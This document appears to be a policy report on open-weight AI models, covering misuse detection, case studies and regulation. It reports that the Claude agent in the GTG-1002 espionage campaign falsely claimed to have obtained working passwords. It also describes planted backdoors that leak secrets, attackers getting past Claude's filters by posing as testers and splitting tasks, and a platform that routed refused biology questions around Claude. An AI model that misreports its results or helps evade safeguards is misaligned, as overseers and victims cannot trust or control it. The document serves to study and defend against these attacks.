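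A backdoor is the most worrying case because someone has planted the behaviour and tried to conceal it. In a 2026 demonstration, ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to plant one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. When run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for programming with an AI agent, the model gave away a project's passwords and keys. The researchers concluded that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor.

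Outsiders could show this because they could retrain the model and watch how it behaved. The experiment shows that people with modest resources can plant a backdoor. It doesn't suggest that Alibaba's original model has one, or show how common backdoors are in the models people download.

In a 2026 study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02 per cent of its weights. They targeted a built-in memory that some newer models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, use to retrieve learned information.

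If a backdoor's trigger appeared in one of every million normal requests, a tester who sent 10,000 of them would have only about a one per cent chance of seeing it, while an attacker who knows the trigger could include it in every request.

Comparing the altered model with the original gives researchers a better chance of detecting what changed. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Minder and colleagues, *Narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*. Narrow fine-tuning means training a model further on one small subject. The traces appear when researchers subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, so they need both models' weights.

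The comparison works only if a clean original exists. If the original developer planted the backdoor, or somebody added poisoned text to the pretraining data, there is no clean copy to compare against. Researchers would then have to find a suspicious feature without knowing what to look for, using dictionaries known to miss some features. McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether sparse autoencoders can reveal that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals.

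## What only the operator of a hosted model learns about misuse

The operator of a hosted model has usage records that help it find people who misuse the model. When someone runs a downloaded model, any usage records are on their own computer. Researchers who examine a model's weights can learn a lot about what it can do, but they can't learn from the weights what people have used it for.

### From a suspicious request to a published report

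After an automated filter flags a request, staff look for other accounts belonging to the same people, using clues such as shared network addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian group that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the group, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

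Investigators also have to read related conversations as a group, because people often hide a project by splitting it across conversations. Engineers in northern Yemen who were developing guided missiles spread their work over many sessions so that no single one revealed what they were building. Once the operator understands the project, it closes the accounts, watches for the same people to return, and decides whether to tell victims, the authorities, other companies or the public. It can also use the conversations as examples to improve its filters.

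| Step | On a hosted service | On a stranger's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Filters and staff flag suspicious requests | Only the user sees the requests |
| Linking accounts | Staff compare network addresses and sign-up details | There are no accounts to compare |
| Investigation | Staff read the stored conversations | Any stored conversations are on the user's disk |
| Ban | The operator closes the accounts | Nobody can withdraw the file |
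| Report | The operator warns victims and authorities | The developer has nothing to report |
| Improved filter | The operator applies it to every user | The user can ignore it |

The differences in the table depend on who runs the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can keep records and close accounts just as OpenAI can. A closed-model provider can also have less information about how some business customers use its model, because it has "zero data retention" agreements not to store their prompts and outputs.

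Operators can also learn from many cases at once. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. About 69 per cent of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

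The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and knew enough about to classify. Hackers who avoid detection or run their own models may behave quite differently.

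### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

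The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also broke each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, which would have made the attack hard to detect for a filter that judged one request at a time. Anthropic eventually detected them because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and notified authorities and some of the targets.

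Anthropic published a fairly full description of the attackers' method. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people mainly approved important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It couldn't tell from its records how long the attackers spent on work outside Claude, so Claude's share of the whole operation was probably lower.

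Usage records can also contain false claims of success, so an agent's statement that it has broken into a system isn't proof that it has. Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says it validated a handful of the intrusions, but doesn't explain how.

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the prompts. It also withheld the network addresses and other technical traces that security teams use to check whether the same attacker has targeted them. It gave no evidence for its claim about the Chinese state. Outsiders could judge whether the method was plausible, since it relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, but they couldn't confirm that anyone had used it. The victims and authorities that Anthropic contacted were in a better position to check.

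Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that GTG-1002 had used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its agent chained the techniques together with little human help, which is much easier to see in the model's records than in a victim's.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, victims might still have noticed the intrusions in their network logs. The speed might have suggested automation, since the requests to Claude came at several operations per second. But nobody outside the group would have had the conversations showing which decisions the model made.

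Anthropic's later report gives outsiders more to check. It lists internet domains for some operations and notes that in July 2026 Microsoft published a description of one attack method that a Russian espionage group had used.

### Claude and research that could support biological weapons

The September 2026 report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

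In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters stopped Claude from helping with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute that would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic then looked into who had sent the request.

Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the scientists' questions. But its developers also used Claude through other accounts to build and maintain the platform, and Anthropic could read those conversations.

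Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Anthropic could see these changes because Claude had written much of the code, but couldn't see the other models' answers. A filter can therefore remove misuse from a company's records without stopping the misuse.

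The other cases shared a label but differed in how much Claude helped. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged had provided mainly clerical help. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. That project concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but it aimed to weaken a virus, and the filters did not block it.

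Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and the filters mostly let them continue. One of them used Claude to help write progress reports for a national research programme and told it to keep the identity of some proteins vague, so Anthropic probably knew details that the reports' official readers did not.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and scientists, along with many technical details. Those details could help someone repeat the work, and naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger. But this left the public with almost nothing to check. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". A government that received the names could look for the grant applications or visit the laboratories.

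The five cases don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were worrying. It concludes that companies should offer the most advanced biology features only to vetted users, a rule that the developer of a downloadable model can't enforce.

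### How OpenAI's and Google's reports differ

OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with scams and propaganda, which are easier to check because they leave public traces. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

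OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the progress report. They found it in small numbers on several sites from late October, attached to memes about Takaichi. The memes got few views, and the most popular one on the art site Pixiv had 108. Other researchers could repeat that search. OpenAI also said which of the user's claims it couldn't confirm.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) uses the same approach. It matches two groups of banned accounts to posts on X and puts their impact in the lowest of six categories. Other companies have sometimes provided a check on OpenAI's hacking cases too. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of two groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity.

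Google has a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines information from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins for victims. Mandiant can look for signs of AI use on a victim's computers even if the attacker never used Gemini.

Totals from these companies are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) states that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That number depends on how much misuse there was, but also on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish.

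### Why few reports about open-weight models prove little

Most of the detailed public evidence about misuse comes from hosted services, because their operators can see it. The number of cases the public hears about is roughly

published cases = cases of misuse × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose 1,000 people misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse models on their own computers. Operators detect 30 per cent of the misuse on hosted services, outsiders detect 1 per cent of the misuse on private computers, and a tenth of detected cases become public. The public record would contain 30 cases involving hosted models and one involving a privately run model, even though misuse was equally common. These numbers are invented, but a gap in detection could easily make the record this lopsided.

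In a few cases, companies have learned a little about privately run models because someone who used one also used a monitored service. The user in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and described the wider propaganda effort as relying on locally run models. OpenAI couldn't verify this. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher using Claude to build software for targeting air defences. The researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, but Anthropic had no records of what that model did.

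Hidden misuse is not necessarily widespread, because many people take considerable trouble to use closed models. A hacker described in Anthropic's report used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The two propaganda groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy, though they could have used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. If they found it better or more convenient, that preference may weaken as open-weight models improve.

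Reports of misuse of closed models can still give early warning, because people may soon be able to attempt the same misuse with open-weight models. AISI describes the lag in hacking capability between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

### Other ways to find misuse

Download counts are the easiest substitute to obtain. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the site in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. Developers had also made more than 151,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. These numbers indicate which models are popular, but one download may serve thousands of people or nobody, and the counts don't distinguish legitimate use from misuse.

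Companies that run open-weight models for customers, such as Together AI and Fireworks, have much better information about how the models are used. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, found that models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45 per cent of its weekly traffic by April 2026. Hosting companies could look for misuse much as Anthropic does, but anyone worried about detection can avoid these companies by renting a bare server or buying suitable hardware.

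Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, and security researchers can find the instructions for this in the malware's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported such malware in active operations. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a program called PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's code so that it could avoid antivirus software. A Russian-linked hacking group used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, which used open models on Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting a victim's files.

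PROMPTSTEAL is unusually direct evidence that attackers have used open models, although SiliconANGLE notes that many of the examples Google found were experimental. The method also misses attackers who use a model on their own computer to write malware in advance. Their finished program never contacts the model, so it may look much like one a person wrote.

Seized devices could fill some of that gap, because a suspect's computer may hold both a model and saved conversations. Police usually find this evidence only after they suspect someone, and it may stay confidential until a trial. Public incident databases are easier to consult, but they collect many of their cases from news reports. If journalists learn about misuse mainly from the companies that run hosted models, the databases will have the same gap.

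Anthropic also says it has seen conversations that people thought they were having with Chinese models. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days, by Anthropic's count. In one, a user probably linked to the Chinese military asked whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. Outsiders can't check the allegation. If it's true, Moonshot and DeepSeek could have found the same activity in their own records, since both run hosted services as well as publishing weights.

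### How companies and governments share what they know

Even a careful operator may see only part of a crime. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding people who used several AI models for one operation. Anthropic later found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 fake dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. It used a different company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and another model to make profile pictures. Anthropic shared details with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, whose app stores the apps were designed to deceive.

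The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a more regular way to do this. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Some of these companies publish open-weight models, but all six are American.

It is much less clear how far Chinese developers take part in this sharing. Anthropic's report says the company shared findings with other AI companies but often doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether any were Chinese. Relations are poor, since the same report accuses seven Chinese laboratories of running covert distillation campaigns against Claude.

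Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test a model's capabilities, but they need companies, police or intelligence agencies to tell them who is misusing it. Anthropic says it passes findings to authorities where appropriate, and OpenAI says it works with them too. Governments also warn companies. According to the Manhattan Institute, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September 2026 about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies.

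The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American laboratories are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The safe harbour would protect them from liability when they work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Warning each other about a hacking group seems unlikely to break antitrust law, but agreeing to refuse the same customers might.

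The companies already exchange much information without this protection, so Congress would need to know what else an exemption would allow. It could be limited to technical warnings and stolen accounts, but a broad exemption could let the largest American laboratories act together against cheaper Chinese competitors in the name of security.

The Manhattan Institute proposes that laboratories using the exemption be required, in return, to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once the models have passed independent risk tests. The laboratories could pool what they know about misuse on hosted services, but more people would be using models that no company monitors.

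### Privacy, secrecy and outside checks

To find a few dangerous users, an operator has to scan many innocent users' conversations, which may include medical questions, business plans and journalists' notes. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases may also have had legitimate aims. If Anthropic gave their names to every competitor, one mistaken suspicion could shut a scientist out of all the leading models.

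Zero data retention makes the conflict especially hard to resolve. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it, but the biology platform used it to hide its customers' work. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology features requires companies to keep some data. Keeping more data would help investigators but give customers with confidential material another reason to run an open-weight model themselves.

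Companies keep some details secret to protect their filters, but they also benefit from hiding embarrassing failures and publicising cases that support the policies they want. Either motive can lead them to publish the same short report that outsiders can't verify.

Much of the useful information doesn't identify anyone. Operators could safely publish statistics like those from Guru and colleagues, and security teams can use lists of malicious domains without reading private conversations. Names and full conversations need much stricter limits, but an independent reviewer could examine them confidentially and publish a judgement on whether they support the company's claims. Such a review would have let the public assess Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 and the biology cases without learning who the victims or scientists were.

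## How safety policy depends on what has spread

Once people are using an open-weight model, a government can respond to reports of misuse by warning victims and prosecuting offenders, but it can no longer decide who gets the weights. To act earlier, it has to estimate how much a release would add to what people can already do, and how soon somebody else will publish a model with the same abilities.

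### Comparing a release with what people already have

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm it adds. Suppose the expected damage from hackers next year is $100 million with the models and tools they already have, and $108 million if a developer releases a new model. The marginal risk of the release is then $8 million. Hackers might use the new model in attacks that cost far more than that, but in most of those cases they would have done the same damage with something else.

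Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, estimates how large it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst also asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. When Kapoor and colleagues used this procedure to review earlier studies, they found that the research could not yet establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse.

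Comparing a new release with the models already available keeps regulators from banning releases for no benefit. If people have already downloaded ten equally capable models, blocking an eleventh protects almost nobody and deprives those who would have used it well.

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises expected damage by less than 10 per cent, and five developers in turn each raise it by 8 per cent. If expected damage starts at $100 million, it rises to $108 million after the first release, about $117 million after the second and about $147 million after the fifth. That is a 47 per cent increase, even though every developer followed the rule. Bengio and colleagues warned about this accumulation in the *International AI Safety Report*.

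Simultaneous releases make the problem worse. If two developers plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that its own release adds nothing, because the other model will be available anyway. Both models come out, and neither developer's marginal-risk calculation includes the harm the two releases cause together.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that the baseline also goes down. Once people fix the flaws that a model was good at finding, that model is less dangerous, so the small increases in risk don't all add up. This argument works well for maintained software, but poorly for old hospital equipment that nobody updates or for dangers from knowledge about pathogens, which can't be patched.

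Regulators could instead compare every release with what was available on a fixed date, or limit total risk. But if others had already used up the limit, a developer that held back might change very little. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable way to judge one release, while total risk is a better guide to how much a country should spend on defence.

### How much time the lag gives defenders

If closed models gain a dangerous ability first, defenders can use the delay before open-weight models catch up. The time they have to spare is

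defence window = capability lag − time defenders need

The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The time defenders need varies. In a large organisation, a Windows update usually reaches 90 per cent of devices in seven days, with a forced restart on day 11, according to Anthropic figures reported by SecurityWeek. For vaccines, Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July statement on open weights that defence against a pandemic virus takes several years in the best case. The table uses two years as an illustration.

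| Defence | Time needed | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a finished software patch | 11 days, or 0.4 months | 3.6 months to spare | 6.6 months to spare |
| Developing and distributing a vaccine | 24 months | 20 months too late | 17 months too late |

Two years may be too pessimistic. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, though vaccinating most people took much longer. Even if a vaccine took only 11 months, it would still come four to seven months too late. The lag in the table comes from hacking tests, and nobody has shown that it is the same in biology.

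Vaccine developers also can't start until they know which virus they are fighting, and a warning that models can now help people make viruses doesn't identify one. Defenders would do better to spend the lag on measures that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment, better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The software row makes defence look too easy, since somebody has to find each flaw and write a patch before anyone can install it. That work is also never finished. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and offers only to approved customers. It found 81 unreported high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, even though its maker, Mozilla, had already hardened the code with several generations of AI models.

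Mozilla has released fixes for many of the 81. A defender who searches with this year's best model can therefore expect next year's best model to find more. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model to reach that same level can expect this too.

### When the fix helps the attacker

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a change to its code before users receive the update containing it. The delay between publication and update is called the patch gap.

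In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do this. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out.

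GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. The fastest took 12 hours. The attacker could read a file from a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent about $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 figure excludes a lot of preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. An attacker would have to repeat some of that work, but only once. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same attack should now be harder.

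Neither Zhipu nor any other company hosting the model stopped the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say nothing else distinguished them from real attackers.

Defenders had some warning, because Anthropic had reported that its closed Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Now that an open-weight model can do similar work, the months of lag between closed and open-weight models no longer help against this attack. Each time a fix becomes public, users have only days to receive it before attackers can exploit the flaw. If a fix becomes public a week before users receive it and an attack takes two days to build, users are exposed for five days.

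Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla announced its own changes on 29 October. Mozilla plans to stagger fixes to different layers of the browser's defences, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next. It already keeps some tests confidential until users have the fix.

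Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall, and their study doesn't settle it. Finding the weakness before criminals were known to be using it also helped Mozilla.

### What each policy can still change

A policy can slow the spread of knowledge only while somebody still controls that knowledge. After that, governments and companies can only reduce the harm people do with it.

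| Policy | What it can affect | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities in weights that are still private | Once anyone has downloaded the weights |
| Training-data filtering | Facts the model has not yet learned | After pretraining, or once a similar unfiltered model is public |
| Staged release | Who can use a finished model first | Once equally capable weights are public |
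| Documentation duties | Written knowledge of methods, tests and safeguards | For sensitive methods, once the developer has published them |
| Export controls | Chips for training, and access to hosted models | Once the chips have arrived or the weights are online |
| Limits on distillation | Skills that a student model could copy from a closed model's answers | Once a competitor has collected the answers |
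| Incident reporting | What operators know about misuse | For the first victims, and for misuse that no operator can see |
| Public defences | The damage people can do with a capability | When an attack arrives before the fix |

A regulator that wants developers to filter their training data must ask for it long before there is a finished model to test. Even then, an attacker can choose a different model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering helps most in the most capable open-weight model available, because an attacker has no equally capable alternative.

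Test results should also affect how widely a model is released. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with more access as a developer shows that it can control the risks. They point out that one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Voluntary testing hasn't solved this problem, since RAND found that only one of 37 open-weight model families met all four of its proposed evaluation standards.

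A developer can hold back a model's weights long enough for one round of security repairs, but not for every future round. Axios reports that Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. That is slightly longer than the 11 days in the Windows example, so the partners could have found and fixed some existing flaws. But the delay couldn't protect Firefox users from attacks based on fixes that Mozilla published in September and October, because those fixes didn't exist yet.

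Documentation requirements can conflict. A company that runs a downloaded model needs to know which safeguards it has and how they fail, but competitors learn from the same kind of report how to train a model without those safeguards. Regulators could ask for full test results and much less detail about training methods, though keeping the methods secret would probably delay their spread by only a few months.

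Export controls work best on physical goods. Amodei argues that China can't make enough advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States does. But smugglers can evade the controls. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Controls also don't stop a trained model from spreading, because its weights can be copied across borders without a physical shipment.

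American officials have applied export controls to hosted models too. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A regulator could never bring about such a shutdown of Kimi K3, because it is an open-weight model. The power is also blunt, since American customers lost access even though the directive didn't target them.

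Incident reports and distillation limits both depend on the operator of a hosted service noticing a problem. A rule could extend reporting to companies that host open-weight models for customers, but the Firefox study suggests that these companies may currently notice little.

### The rules in Europe, the United States and China

The EU AI Act contains the most detailed rules for open-weight models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

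Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model, and if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

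The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the computing used in pretraining is

calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

According to DeepSeek, its V3 model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, with relatively little further training. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active weights, would pass the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens.

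Gomes identifies a second gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing a model's refusals takes far too little computing to qualify. Someone who removes refusals in order to commit a crime would be unlikely to comply with those duties anyway, but the rule could matter for websites and companies that openly distribute altered models.

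The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act recognizes that developers can't monitor a model after people download it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code asks developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but its threshold may exclude many of them. By the formula above, K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens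 of pretraining to reach the threshold, although reinforcement learning also counts.

SB 53 also addresses the rising baseline in an unusual way. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a large AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's model, to show that its own model adds nothing.

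New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Faster reporting helps most with hosted models, because a developer of open-weight models may learn about an incident from the news, at the same time as the state does.

According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but mostly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing for dangerous abilities.

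All of these laws are much easier to enforce against developers than against users. A government can fine a company for releasing an untested model within its jurisdiction, but the fine doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and a developer abroad may never pay it.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models started a public argument. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft then posted the letter with a longer list of signatories that included OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

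*Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) summarises the signatories' case. They argue that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train them, and let companies keep control of their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They accept that open weights carry distinct risks, but think prohibition is the wrong response. In their view, relying only on closed models creates single points of failure, and openness helps people find flaws. They ask the government for more computing resources, shared datasets and shared evaluation methods.

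They also defended distillation as an ordinary way to improve models, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison. They wanted the government to address unlawful copying through targeted laws and contracts, without restricting the technique itself.

Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never supported a ban on open-weight models and that a ban wouldn't address his main concerns. A rule for legitimate American businesses wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to be running one. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing the model.

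He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

The two sides are closer than they appeared during the argument. Both oppose a ban, see value in open models and want targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagree about what to assume before anyone has tested a model. The signatories expect openness to improve safety. Amodei doubts this, especially in biology, where an attacker might work much faster than people can produce and distribute a vaccine. He wants tests to settle the question for each model.

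The defence window supports his view on vaccines, at least if models become good enough to guide someone through the laboratory work. The evidence on software is more mixed. Since Mozilla signed the letter, researchers have used an open-weight model to break its browser, and a closed model has helped repair it.

The same test would affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model fails, its developer can add stronger filters and account checks and still sell it. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on those, so it would have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. A mandatory test could therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights of a very capable model, even though Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category. He thinks test results should determine whether such a model can be published, and that new training methods may make open-weight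 models safer.

Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers could benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Meta, IBM and Reflection AI publish open-weight models. These interests on both sides are a good reason to have somebody independent run the tests, though they don't show which side is right about the risks.

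Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work. If only American developers had to pass the tests, attackers could download a Chinese model. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because it would also suffer in a pandemic. That seems more plausible than cooperation against hacking, which governments also use for espionage.

### Whether restriction can make people less safe

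Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models could move risk to places where nobody can see it. People who lose legitimate access may turn to unofficial copies, depend more heavily on foreign cloud companies, or use providers outside the reach of Western regulators. Most countries have few other options, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A government that can't train its own model may see a downloaded one as its only way to avoid sending citizens' data abroad.

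His evidence that users would move is indirect. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people will break an office rule to use a tool that is useful and easy to access, but not how many would seek out an illegal copy of a very large model. The chip smuggling he describes is done by organised traders rather than ordinary users.

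Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to fine-tuning, since ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to break a model's safety training through OpenAI's own service. But OpenAI can check the training data that customers upload, change the rules and close accounts. Restricting the publication of weights wouldn't fix that weakness, but the company hosting the model could still respond to it.

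The argument is stronger for defenders. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in because hosted models refused to help. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight because of a government letter. If every capable model were hosted, a hospital or power company could lose an important security tool because of someone else's decision.

Gomes would put controls into the chips that run models instead of restricting the weights. For example, a chip could produce a signed record of the software it is running and limit large jobs that lack one. An international body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee the system. In principle, these controls would cover models that people have already downloaded, which almost no other policy does.

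It would take years, though, and people would go on using the chips they already own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Controls on new data-centre chips would therefore miss many of the models that worry people today. Extending the controls to home computers would raise the civil-liberties problems that Gomes acknowledges.

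### The Manhattan Institute's trade

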